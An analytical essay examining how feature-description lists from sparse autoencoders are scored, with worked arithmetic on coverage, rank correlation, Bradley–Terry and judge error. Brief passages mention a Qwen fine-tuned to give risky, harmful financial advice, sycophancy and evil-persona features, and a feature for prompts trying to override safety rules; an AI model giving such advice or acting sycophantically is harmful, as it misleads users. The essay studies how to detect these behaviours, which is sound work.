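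The formula also gives every field equal weight. The language field, which in the example records only that the paragraph is in English, contributes 1/24 of the score, as much as the topic. Zhang and colleagues offer a version of BERTScore that gives rare words more weight, because they usually convey more about a sentence. A similar correction would reduce the weight of any field whose value is the same for most turns.

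### False descriptions

The last description in the example, "Numerical measurements", is false because the paragraph contains no measurements. But it is the closest match to a field that records their absence, so it provides the 0.75. Deleting it would lower the score at k = 1 from 0.80 to 0.70, which means a false description can raise the score.

The similarities are invented, but embedding models do have this weakness. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which get similar vectors. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited software that uses cosine similarity to decide whether two instructions mean the same thing. An instruction to withhold a study drug and one to administer it had a similarity of 0.96, because most of the words were the same. The severity of the problem depends on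 the model. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best models separated them fairly well (AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90), though his test sets had only ten pairs of each type. Der and colleagues describe no such test of the model they used.

As in the matching test, false descriptions that match nothing do not lower the score. Adding "Wedding speeches" to the list in the example, with a similarity of 0.2 to every field, changes none of the top-k sets, so the score stays the same.

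Both kinds of error are plausible, because published feature descriptions are often wrong. *FADE* (2025), a framework for evaluating them, found a substantial number of inaccurate ones. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examines a feature that Neuronpedia, a public library of SAE features, labels as third-person singular verbs. The feature is actually active on the word "Hates" in film titles, and texts written to fit the published label don't activate it. In a list for a text about films, the wrong label would probably go unnoticed, because nearly every English text contains a third-person singular verb.

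Der and colleagues' own examples raise the same question. One is a computer graphics paper on rendering grass. They credit the turn-averaged SAE with identifying six aspects of the paper, including video games and deep learning, based on descriptions such as "Video game mechanics, tips, and lore explanations". The paper's abstract is about drawing individual blades of grass in real time. That is relevant to games but hardly to their lore, and the abstract does not mention neural networks. If these descriptions are false, they should have counted against the list.

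A language model judge can do better than cosine similarity, since it should notice that "Numerical measurements" contradicts a summary that records none. But the judge is asked only which list is more complete, so it may or may not penalize false entries. It also can't check "The word 'apple'", because it reads a summary that mentions only two common fruits, not the turn itself. To measure accuracy separately, a researcher could show the judge the turn and ask whether each description is true. Reporting the percentage of true descriptions beside the coverage score would show which lists are more complete because they include many wrong guesses.

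### Near-duplicates

A repeated description gives a reader no new information, but it can raise the embedding score. Suppose we add "Information about food and recipes" to the list in the example, with similarities of 0.79, 0.44 and 0.41, almost the same as those of "Facts about food and cooking". The score stays the same at k = 1, but at k = 2 the average for the domain field rises from 0.70 to 0.795, which raises the whole score from 0.65 to 0.68.

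The published averages do not rule out something like this. Der and colleagues give results for several values of k, so we can work out the average similarity of the second, third and later descriptions. For the turn-averaged SAE, the closest description to a field has a similarity of 0.681, the second 0.661, the third 0.647, and the fourth and fifth about 0.633. For the per-token SAE pooled by maximum, the closest description has a similarity of 0.639. The turn-averaged SAE's fourth and fifth descriptions are thus about as close to a field as the per-token SAE's first. The turn-averaged descriptions may cover each aspect from several useful angles, or they may repeat each other. Repetition cannot explain why the turn-averaged SAE ranks first, because it also leads at k = 1, where duplicates bring no benefit.

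Both kinds of list can contain repetition. In a separate experiment, Der and colleagues looked for features that are more active when the model writes poetically. All ten top per-token descriptions refer to poetry or verse, and two are almost identical: "Rhyming end-words and stressed syllables in poetry" and "Rhyming end-words and stressed syllables in poetic verse". Eight of the ten turn-averaged descriptions also refer to poems or poetic language. Some overlap is expected because the experiment selected for poetic features, but a single poem could activate many of them at once.

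Research on SAE dictionaries suggests that redundancy is greatest among the features most likely to appear in a list of the strongest features in a turn. Zhang and Wang call two features redundant if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They ranked features by dominance, the average share of total activation that a feature contributes, and found that features in the top quarter typically have 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

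*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends looking for duplicate features by comparing their directions, and says that features which tend to be active together are further evidence of duplication. However, features with similar directions and effects may rarely be active together. In one of Zhang and Wang's SAEs, a feature active on "the" and another active on possessives such as "whose" have directions with a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations made the same word more likely. In their sample, one was active 316 times and the other 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, because the SAE has split one direction into pieces for different contexts. Sharding could especially affect the per-token lists. Each token may activate only one of the pieces,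 but pooling collects features from the whole turn, so several pieces can end up in the same list.

Redundant features do not always produce redundant phrases, however. An explainer would probably describe those two as definite articles and possessives, and a reader would see no repetition. Across Zhang and Wang's SAEs, the similarity of two directions correlates only moderately with the similarity of their descriptions (rank correlation 0.42). Features with different uses can also get the same label. McCann notes that the experts who labelled 101 features "plural nouns" sometimes added remarks such as "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts". A coverage test that penalised repetition would have to compare the phrases as well as the directions, since the reader of a list sees only the phrases.

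### What equal length controls

Adding descriptions to a list can never lower its embedding score, because the k closest descriptions in the longer list are at least as close as those in the original. A method could therefore improve its score by listing more features.

Chance alone makes this effect large. Suppose a list consists of descriptions unrelated to the text, and their similarities to a field are normally distributed with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.07. On average, the closest of ten such descriptions will have a similarity of 0.51, the closest of 128 will have 0.58, and the closest of 1,000 will have 0.63. These figures are invented, but the gain of 0.07 from ten descriptions to 128 is larger than the gap between the first and last configurations in the real test (0.046 at k = 3).

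Der and colleagues avoid this bias in the pairwise test by giving the judge two lists of equal length, though they do not specify the length. Neither method then gets more attempts than the other, but one list may still contain more true statements, or more distinct ones. A list of fifty descriptions is much more useful to a reader if forty of them are true and distinct than if only ten are.

It also does not control how much a single description covers. The turn-averaged SAE has the entry "Assistant writing enthusiastic poems about technical/scientific topics", which for a suitable turn would fit the fields for text type, tone and domain. The per-token SAE has the entry "The word 'design' and its inflected forms", which expresses one fact about the text, and none of the 24 fields records which words a text uses.

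## Why the two criteria choose different winners

A list of descriptions can summarize a text well and still fail to identify it, because many of the descriptions are also true of many other texts. Suppose a chatbot explains, in a friendly numbered list, how to remove limescale from a kettle with vinegar. In a matching test, the judge sees this response beside three distractors: friendly numbered lists about cleaning an oven and repotting a cactus, and a sonnet about the sea. One method produces five general descriptions of the response, and another produces five specific ones.

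| Field of the summary | General list | Specific list |
|---|---|---|
| Domain: household tasks | "Practical advice for the home" | "Kettles and boiling water" |
| Text type: instructions | "Step-by-step instructions" | none |
| Structure: numbered list | "Numbered lists" | none |
| Tone: friendly | "Friendly, encouraging replies" | none |
| Audience: general public | "Explanations for beginners" | none |
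| Quantitative content: a few volumes | none | "Amounts in millilitres" |
| No corresponding field | none | "The word 'vinegar'", "Limescale", "Rinsing and draining" |

The general list covers five of the six fields, and the specific list covers two. But the general list is equally true of the oven and cactus instructions, so the judge can rule out only the sonnet. It must then guess among the three remaining candidates, and will be right a third of the time. The specific list fits only one candidate, so the judge should find it every time.

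The two criteria, as defined, need not conflict. General descriptions can jointly identify a text if the properties they name are independent. If each of five independent properties is true of half of all texts, only one text in 32 has all five. With ten candidates, a judge that discards every candidate lacking any of the five and guesses among the rest will be right 87% of the time. If the five properties always occur together, it will be right 20% of the time. A list with 128 entries also has room for both general and specific descriptions. The nested SAE's lists consist almost entirely of turn-level features, although it might have been expected to supply both kinds.

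### How far the rankings disagree

Der and colleagues first describe their results on the two criteria as "opposite rankings" and later, more cautiously, as "contrasting results". The stronger phrase is fair for the two winners, since each beats the other on its own criterion, but it does not fit the full orders, from best to worst:

| Rank | Matching | Pairwise coverage | Five-way coverage | Embedding coverage |
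|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Per-token, maximum | Turn-averaged | Turn-averaged | Turn-averaged |
| 2 | Per-token, sum | Per-token, maximum | Per-token, sum | Nested, sum |
| 3 | Turn-averaged | Per-token, sum | Per-token, maximum | Per-token, sum |
| 4 | Nested, sum | Nested, sum | Nested, sum | Nested, maximum |
| 5 | Nested, maximum | Nested, maximum | Nested, maximum | Per-token, maximum |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. If d is the difference between an item's ranks in two orders of n items, the correlation is

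ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Between matching and pairwise coverage, the turn-averaged SAE moves by two places and each per-token configuration by one. The sum of squares is 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Der and colleagues do not report these correlations, but the same arithmetic on their published orders gives all six:

| | Pairwise coverage | Five-way coverage | Embedding coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
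| Matching | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Pairwise coverage | | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Five-way coverage | | | 0.5 |

The judge's pairwise coverage order is closer to its matching order (0.7) than to the embedding order (0.3), although the embedding test is also meant to measure coverage. Matching and pairwise coverage rank eight of the ten pairs of configurations the same way. They differ only on whether the turn-averaged SAE is better than each of the two per-token configurations. The two orders may be similar because a list full of features unrelated to the turn gives a judge little useful information in either task.

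The correlations are based on only five configurations, which come from three SAEs. Of the 120 possible orders of five items, 14 have a correlation of at least 0.7 with any given order, so chance alone would produce such agreement about 12% of the time. The correlations show that these particular rankings are not opposite, but they are weak evidence of how discrimination and coverage are related in general.

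### From better coverage to a better method

Der and colleagues conclude that turn-averaged features describe a text's high-level characteristics more completely. A reader could easily go further and argue that method A covers more, so A is the better interpretability method. That argument needs four premises:

1. A's lists really do cover more of the summary.
2. The summary is neutral, so its fields do not suit one method's features better than another's.
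3. A list that describes the text well also describes what the model is doing with it.
4. The people who will use the method need this kind of description more than any other.

The turn-averaged SAE's lead in coverage is the best supported of these, since that SAE comes first in all three tests. It is much more doubtful that the summary is neutral. Der and colleagues list the whole-response properties that interpretability researchers want to identify when they explain why they average activations: topic, style, persona and safety-relevant traits. The schema has fields for topic, tone, persona and safety language. Averaging preserves whatever persists across many tokens, and nearly all the fields concern such properties. Even the topic field calls for the subject "described abstractly".

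*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this. Language models rated how abstract a description is on a scale from 1 to 5, with a rule of thumb for difficult cases based on how much text one would have to read to verify the description. A description verifiable from a token gets 1 or 2, from a sentence 3, and from the full response 4 or 5. By this rule, most of the 24 fields belong at the top of the scale. Nobody can tell from one word whether an answer is formulaic, covers its subject in depth or invites a follow-up question. The language field is an exception, because one sentence is usually enough to identify the language.

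A different reference might have produced a different winner. If the fields had recorded the people and products named, the rarest words, the exact figures and the repeated phrases, the per-token SAE would probably have done much better. Der and colleagues could test this by adding such fields and reporting the two groups separately. The choice of fields does not mean that anyone rigged the test, since Claude designed the schema and a summary is bound to be fairly abstract. The matching test is not neutral either, because a few distinctive words are enough to find the correct match among random distractors.

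Der and colleagues reasonably answer this objection by saying that they expect turn-averaged features to do better on tasks that concern a whole turn, such as summarising a long exchange or judging whether a response shows a certain persona. For those tasks, abstract properties are the right reference. However, this limits the conclusion that theirs is the better method to whole-turn tasks, and it is still a prediction that their other experiments support only in part.

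In one experiment, Der and colleagues gave Qwen pairs of system prompts, one encouraging a trait and one suppressing it, and looked for the features most active in the encouraged responses relative to the suppressed ones. For sycophancy, the turn-averaged list was mostly about praise, flattery and encouragement, while the top per-token description was about a "jailbroken" AI producing harmful content. For an evil persona, both lists were largely relevant. For hallucination, the top turn-averaged feature was "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events", which is nearly the opposite of making things up. They conclude that both kinds of SAE can reveal relevant features.

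They also built attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the model's output. In one case, they wrote a system prompt with twelve paragraphs and asked eight questions, each about one paragraph. With all three kinds of SAE, the graphs attributed more influence to the relevant paragraph than they did for a neutral question, and the increases were almost equal. In another case, a 14-turn conversation ended in repetitive nonsense. The graph from the turn-averaged SAE traced this to a feature for prompts that try to override safety rules. The per-token SAE had no such feature, and its graph led to features labelled "chemical compound names" and "JSON". The difference is striking, but it comes from one conversation and a graph that the researchers assembled partly by hand.

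The nested SAE design did worst with the judge on both discrimination and coverage, but it did best on broader measurements of how much of the model's computation each design accounts for. On 300 conversations, Der and colleagues calculated how much of the influence in each graph passed through features rather than through the error left over when an SAE reconstructs the activations imperfectly. The nested SAE scored highest on both versions of this measure, followed by the per-token SAE and then the turn-averaged one. These were new SAEs, trained on different layers and on both sides of the conversation, so the comparison with the earlier tests is between designs, not individual SAEs.

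That result bears on the premise that describing the text amounts to describing the model. A list can describe the text without describing the model at all. For example, Claude's structured summary, used as a list, would have perfect coverage of itself, but it contains no information about Qwen because Claude wrote it from the text alone.

### Other sets of criteria

Researchers also use other criteria, and some have run into similar conflicts. Kempf and colleagues compared two methods of model diffing, which means finding out how two language models behave differently. Both methods use the models' responses to the same 1,000 prompts to produce hypotheses, such as that one model uses more tables. In the first method, a language model lists the differences between paired responses, then summarises clusters of similar differences. The second runs the responses through a third model fitted with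 an SAE and forms hypotheses from the features whose frequency differs most between the two models' responses.

To evaluate a hypothesis h, a judge reads n new pairs of responses and decides which response in each pair fits h better, or that neither does. Its verdict J is 1 if it picks the model named in the hypothesis, −1 if it picks the other model and 0 if it picks neither. Kempf and colleagues then calculate

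frequency f(h) = (number of pairs with J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy acc(h) = (number of pairs with J = 1) / (number of pairs with J ≠ 0)

Accuracy resembles discrimination, because it measures how well the hypothesis tells the two models apart. Frequency is closer to coverage, because it measures how much of the models' behaviour the hypothesis is about. Earlier work used a single score, the share of correct verdicts minus the share of wrong ones, which equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Kempf and colleagues point out that this score is 0.1 both for a hypothesis with 10% frequency and 100% accuracy and for one with 100% frequency and 55% accuracy.

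The results include a more worrying case, a version of Qwen that had received additional training on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, for a combined score of 0.03. The hypothesis that its responses are shorter had an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%, for a combined score of 0.73. Anyone checking the model for safety would care far more about the harmful advice, but its combined score is more than twenty times lower.

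Kempf and colleagues also had three language models rate each hypothesis for interestingness and abstraction. The two methods were about equal in accuracy, frequency and interestingness, but the method without an SAE consistently produced more abstract hypotheses. Their average abstraction ratings were between 3.8 and 4.3 in the three experiments, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE method. For example, both methods found that a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, which a direct count confirmed (13.9% of responses, up from 0.7%). The hypothesis from the method without an SAE described tables that organise information, while the one from the SAE method described more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in plain text. The two hypotheses were almost equally accurate (96.5% and 95.7%), but their abstraction ratings were 3.0 and 1.33.

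In the coverage test, "uses tables" would match the structure field well and "uses pipe characters" would match it badly, so the more abstract description of the same fact would score higher. Kempf and colleagues avoid this by reporting abstraction separately and telling the raters that it doesn't measure quality. A researcher who wants to know about formatting can then prefer the less abstract hypothesis.

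One advantage of coverage over these measures is that it can penalise omissions. Kempf and colleagues also examined a version of Gemma trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method discovered this, yet the hypotheses from both averaged over 87% accuracy because they correctly described other changes. Further checks found that the assumption rarely appeared in responses to these prompts, so there was little to discover. Measures that score only the statements a method produces cannot reveal what it missed, but comparison with an independent reference can if the reference includes the missing item.

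Separate measures can also favour different ways of writing descriptions. *FADE* uses four:

- **Clarity**: a language model writes texts that fit the description, and the score is high if they activate the feature more than ordinary texts do.
- **Responsiveness**: a language model rates ordinary texts for the described concept, and the score is high if the texts that contain it activate the feature more than those that don't.
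- **Purity**: this uses the same ratings, but the score falls if texts without the concept are among those that activate the feature most.
- **Faithfulness**: the researchers change the feature's strength while the model writes and measure how much more often the concept appears in the output.

Faithfulness is (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀), where R₀ is the share of continuations in which the concept appears with the feature switched off, and R is the share at the most effective strength. If R is smaller than R₀, faithfulness is zero. An increase from 5% to 24% scores 0.2.

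The measures can disagree about a single description. One feature is active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Clarity was low, because texts about belts do not activate the feature, while responsiveness and purity were high, because ordinary texts that activate it strongly do contain the word. The same happens when *FADE* compares four sources of descriptions for SAE features:

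| Source of the description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples, refined prompts | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Neuronpedia's existing labels | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Word statistics (TF-IDF) | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Words the feature promotes in the output | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The refined prompts win on the three measures that concern the feature's input, and the descriptions based on output words win on the one that concerns its output. As one would expect, each source does best on the kind of evidence it uses. The developers had also used *FADE* to refine the prompts, which probably adds to the prompts' lead. Individual neurons and SAE features also win on different measures, with the neurons of Gemma 2 scoring higher on clarity (0.67 against 0.57) and the SAE features on purity (0.69 against 0.61).

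Some criteria conflict directly with coverage. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a system that writes feature descriptions, which a judge then filters. The judge's prompt caps the specificity score at 2 for labels such as "sentence endings" or "headings, descriptions, or reports", unless the description names a much more concrete role that the active tokens share. One of the turn-averaged SAE's features is described as "Generic essay-style responses on broad topics". This description would be useful for the text type field of a suitable turn, but the judge would probably give it a low specificity score.

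Some criteria also don't measure how abstract a feature is. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate 100 features per method from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations were. The per-token feature for the word "design", for example, should do well on this measure. Zeng and colleagues trained their SAE on activations from several layers, choosing for each token the layer that most influences the model's prediction. It scored 4.44, compared with 4.15 to 4.25 for three alternatives.

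### Whether better scores mean better steering

A practical task could help decide between the criteria. The most common is steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to the model's activations as it generates text, to make the output express the feature's concept. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, the SAE with the highest consistency score also steered best. GPT-4o preferred the steered response to the original in 62.5% of cases when the researchers amplified features associated with helpful responses, and in 35.0% when they suppressed them. Features associated with harmful responses had the reverse effect. None of the four other SAEs showed the expected effect in all four conditions. However, a single SAE leading on both measures is weak evidence that consistency and steering performance are generally correlated.

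Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this relationship in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, using 90 SAEs that covered three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with the detection score from SAEBench. To measure steering, they sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a judge give the steered text separate ratings from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so text that expresses the concept but ignores the instruction gets zero.

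They compared the SAEs in pairs using Kendall's τ-b, another rank correlation. Ignoring ties, it is the share of pairs that the two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The result was 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419), which means the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A detection score is therefore some guide to steering, but not a reliable enough one for choosing between two particular SAEs.

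The correlation also varied with the SAEs' sparsity and design. It was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token (0.54), and slightly negative for those with 520 or more. Each sparsity level had only 15 SAEs, so the negative values could easily be due to chance. Across designs, the correlation ranged from −0.20 to 0.42. Wang and colleagues did not measure coverage, so lists with better coverage might predict steering better or worse.

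Many features hardly affect the output, so Wang and colleagues then selected the features whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This more than doubled the average steering score for each of the three models. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from the selection was −0.07, with an interval that includes zero. They conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears for the features that steer best.

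The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a percentage gain depends on the starting score. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable SAE's from 0.20 to 0.45. The more interpretable SAE is better for steering before and after selection, but its gain is 125%, compared with 200% for the other. Since interpretable SAEs tended to start with higher scores, a correlation near or below zero between interpretability and percentage gain is unsurprising, even if they remain better for steering. Correlating interpretability with the steering scores after selection would be a more direct test.

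## From single verdicts to a ranking of methods

A single verdict in the pairwise coverage test concerns two lists and one text. Ranking the five configurations means combining 20,000 of these verdicts, and the simplest way is to average win rates. Let wᵢⱼ be the share of texts on which the judge prefers method i to method j. With n methods, the average win rate of method i is

Wᵢ = (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ, summed over the other methods j

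*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025) describes a general-purpose judging tool that ranks outputs in this way. The turn-averaged SAE's 87.9% is likewise the mean of four win rates, including the 79.7% against the max-pooled per-token SAE.

### The effect of weak competitors

A method's average win rate depends on which other methods it is compared with. The nested SAE pooled by maximum wins only 3.4% of its comparisons, so it raises the averages of the other four configurations. The published averages allow a rough estimate of what those four averages would be without it.

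The turn-averaged SAE's four win rates add up to 4 × 87.9% = 351.6%. If it beats the weakest configuration on every turn, its other three win rates add up to 251.6% and average 83.9%, the lowest average possible. The weakest configuration's own win rates add up to 13.6%, so each opponent beats it at least 86.4% of the time. The turn-averaged SAE's other three win rates therefore average at most 88.4%. The same arithmetic gives a range for each of the others.

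| Configuration | All five competing | Without nested, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 87.9% | 83.9–88.4% |
| Per-token, maximum | 67.0% | 56.0–60.5% |
| Per-token, sum | 60.2% | 46.9–51.5% |
| Nested, sum | 31.5% | 8.7–13.2% |

The verdicts are all unchanged, but the average win rate of the nested SAE pooled by sum falls by more than half. The ranking of the methods stays the same, and the turn-averaged SAE's lead over the runner-up grows from 20.9 points to at least 23.3.

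In other cases, a weak competitor can change the order. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) gives an example with three models and three tests. Model A scores 10 on every test, and model B scores 12, 12 and 8, so B beats A on two of the three tests. If model C scores 9 on every test, A beats C on all three and B beats C on two, so A and B both have an average win rate of 67%. Adding a second copy of C puts A ahead by 78% to 67%, although B still beats A on two of the three tests.

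### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model replaces the average with an estimate of each method's strength. It gives method i a positive number sᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

The model therefore uses one number to describe a method on every text and against every opponent, and it is usually fitted as if the verdicts were independent. Under these assumptions, odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time.

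A Bradley–Terry model is useful when some methods have faced stronger opponents than others. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a tournament in which language models play a strategy game, each model played between 3 and 15 matches, so the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to adjust for the opponents. The Bradley–Terry ranking agreed with a ranking by points per match, but the researchers warned that this was "expected rather than reassuring", because both came from the same few results.

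When every method meets every other equally often, as in the coverage test, the model ranks the methods in the same order as their average win rates, because the best-fitting strengths reproduce each method's total number of wins. The strengths can still be used to check the model's assumptions. Fitting the model to the five published averages, with the per-token SAE pooled by sum set to 1, gives strengths of about 4.3 for the turn-averaged SAE, 1.4 for the per-token SAE pooled by maximum, and 0.21 and 0.02 for the nested configurations. Under these strengths, the turn-averaged SAE should beat the per-token SAE pooled by maximum on 75.5% of turns. Der and colleagues observed 79.7%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, so a single strength per method is a fair but inexact approximation here.

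The Bradley–Terry model doesn't remove the influence of other competitors either. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) show in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that, without ties, the average win rate gives the same order as the Borda count, an election rule that gives each of n candidates n − 1 points for each first place, n − 2 for each second place, and so on. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leaderboard Hacking* that Bradley–Terry rankings implicitly follow the Borda count too, and so share its weaknesses. In their test on over 100,000 human votes comparing 55 chatbots, adding ten copies of a carefully chosen competitor moved one model from 19th place to 4th, though most models gained one to seven places.

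This can happen unintentionally. The five configurations in the coverage test come from three SAEs, and trying a third pooling rule on the nested SAE would probably add another weak opponent. Reporting the win rate for every pair, as Der and colleagues do, lets readers see how each opponent affected a method's average.

A ranking is also easier to overturn when the top competitors are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two of 57,477 preferences changed the leader of one chatbot ranking. The turn-averaged SAE's lead is far more secure. Bringing the runner-up level on average win rate would require reversing at least 836 verdicts, about 4% of the total.

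### Cycles and ties

A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such preferences are intransitive, and no ranking of the three can agree with all of them. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for these cycles in comparisons of chatbot answers. GPT-4-Turbo produced them on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three chatbots were similarly good. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each verdict. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, the rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These judges are now old, so their rates are only a rough guide to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

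A judge can produce a cycle without misreading anything. Suppose three lists are compared on three fields of a summary, and their order from best to worst is A, B, C on topic, B, C, A on tone, and C, A, B on structure. A judge that prefers whichever list is better on more fields will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests a related explanation, that a model may apply several consistent orderings at different times, which look incoherent when mixed.

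Both can easily occur when a criterion has 24 fields. One remedy is to ask the judge for a separate verdict on each field. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) tried this with checklists for 100 prompts and found fewer cycles than when the judge gave one overall score, but some remained.

In the coverage test, cycles could affect single turns but not the overall result. The turn-averaged SAE's win rates against the three opponents other than the per-token SAE pooled by maximum add up to 271.9%. Since no rate can exceed 100%, each must be at least 71.9%, so the turn-averaged SAE beats every opponent head to head. Similar arithmetic shows that both nested configurations lose to both per-token ones, and that the nested configuration pooled by maximum is the worse of the two. The only result the averages don't determine is which per-token configuration beats the other, and the order is consistent either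 way.

They also limit how often cycles occur on single turns. Among three lists without a cycle, exactly one beats both others, so if list i wins wᵢ of its four comparisons on a turn, the number of cyclic triples is 10 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2. The published averages are uneven enough that at most about one of the ten triples per turn can be cyclic on average, compared with 2.5 for coin tossing. The judge compared every pair on every turn, so the exact number could be counted from the verdicts.

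Allowing the judge to rate two lists equal also complicates the ranking. Suppose A wins 30 comparisons, B wins 20 and 50 are ties. Ignoring the ties gives A a win rate of 60%, while counting each as half a win, as in *Age of LLM*, gives 55%. The second figure better reflects how often the judge rated the lists equal. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) notes that ties can also be inconsistent with other verdicts. For example, a judge might rate A equal to B and B equal to C, yet rate A above C. This could happen simply because the judge doesn't detect either small difference but does detect their sum.

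A more elaborate approach treats the absence of a preference as information. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) ask a judge how two items differ and record which properties it mentions. Their model extends Bradley–Terry by assuming that the judge mentions a property with probability σ(f(Δ) + γ). The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, Δ is the difference between the items' scores on that property, f increases with the size of the difference, and γ is the judge's general tendency to mention the property. If the judge doesn't mention a property, the items probably have similar scores on it.

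### Predicting ranks from pairwise verdicts

The five-way test produces mean ranks instead of win rates, but the two are directly related. On any one turn, a list's rank is 1 plus the number of lists above it. If the judge's ranking agrees with its pairwise verdicts, those are the lists that beat it. Averaging over all turns gives the mean rank Rᵢ:

Rᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ (1 − wᵢⱼ) = 1 + (n − 1)(1 − Wᵢ)

For the turn-averaged SAE, this is 1 + 4 × 0.121 = 1.48. The predictions below are calculated from the published average win rates, and the last column gives the mean ranks that Der and colleagues observed.

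| Configuration | Predicted mean rank | Observed mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 1.48 | 2.03 |
| Per-token, maximum | 2.32 | 2.47 |
| Per-token, sum | 2.59 | 2.36 |
| Nested, sum | 3.74 | 3.36 |
| Nested, maximum | 4.86 | 4.79 |

Der and colleagues call the two orders broadly consistent, which is fair, since only the per-token configurations change places. But the turn-averaged SAE's lead over second place shrinks from a predicted 0.84 ranks to 0.33, and its mean rank of 2.03 corresponds to an average win rate of 74%, not 87.9%. The form of the question therefore greatly affects how much better the method appears.

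Cycles cannot fully explain this. The turn-averaged SAE loses an average of 0.484 comparisons per turn, so it must lose none on at least 51.6% of turns. A list that beats all the others belongs to no cycle and should come first, but the judge ranked the turn-averaged list first on only 44% of turns. So on at least 7% of turns, the judge preferred it to each of the other four lists in pairwise comparisons but did not rank it first when shown all five.

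The judge may have made more random errors with five long lists than with two. But such errors would pull every mean rank towards 3, and the mean rank of the per-token SAE pooled by sum moved away from 3, from 2.59 to 2.36. The judge may also weigh the lists' qualities differently when it sees them together. Asking it to rank three lists at a time would show whether the lead shrinks gradually as lists are added.

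### Standard errors

The turn-averaged SAE's average win rate is based on 8,000 verdicts, four for each of 2,000 turns. If the verdicts were independent, the standard error would be √(0.879 × 0.121 / 8,000), or 0.4 percentage points. They are not independent, because the SAE is likely to win several comparisons on a turn that suits it. In the worst case, it would either win all four comparisons on a turn or lose all four, so there would be only 2,000 independent results and the standard error would be 0.7 points. A standard error that accounts for this grouping is said to be clustered by turn.

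Computing the exact clustered error requires the individual verdicts. One way to do it is the bootstrap, which draws 2,000 turns at random from the original 2,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the win rates. Doing this many times shows how much the win rates vary. Each drawn turn must keep all ten of its verdicts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) likewise advises keeping paired results together when resampling to compare two language models on the same questions.

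Even the larger standard error is tiny compared with the 20.9-point lead, but it covers only the choice of turns. Retraining the SAEs from different random seeds would produce different features, and another run of the explainer would produce different descriptions. A different judge might also prefer different lists. Using more turns would reduce the standard error but none of these uncertainties. To measure the effect of training, for example, researchers would have to train several SAEs of each type.

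*Whose Gold?* (2026) shows how large this omitted uncertainty can be. When expert annotators replaced crowd workers, the win rates of six language models shifted with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, more than twice the worst-case error above. The six models stayed in the same order, but resampling the items gave an estimated 28% chance that at least one would change places. With ten models spread over the same range of win rates, the chance would be 86%. These figures come from a change of human annotators, so they don't apply directly to a change of language-model judge.

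### Correcting for a judge's errors

If a judge makes mistakes, its observed win rate can differ from the true one however many verdicts it gives. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests. For a comparison of methods A and B, sensitivity is the probability that the judge chooses A when A is truly better, and specificity is the probability that it chooses B when B is. The observed win rate of A is then

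observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

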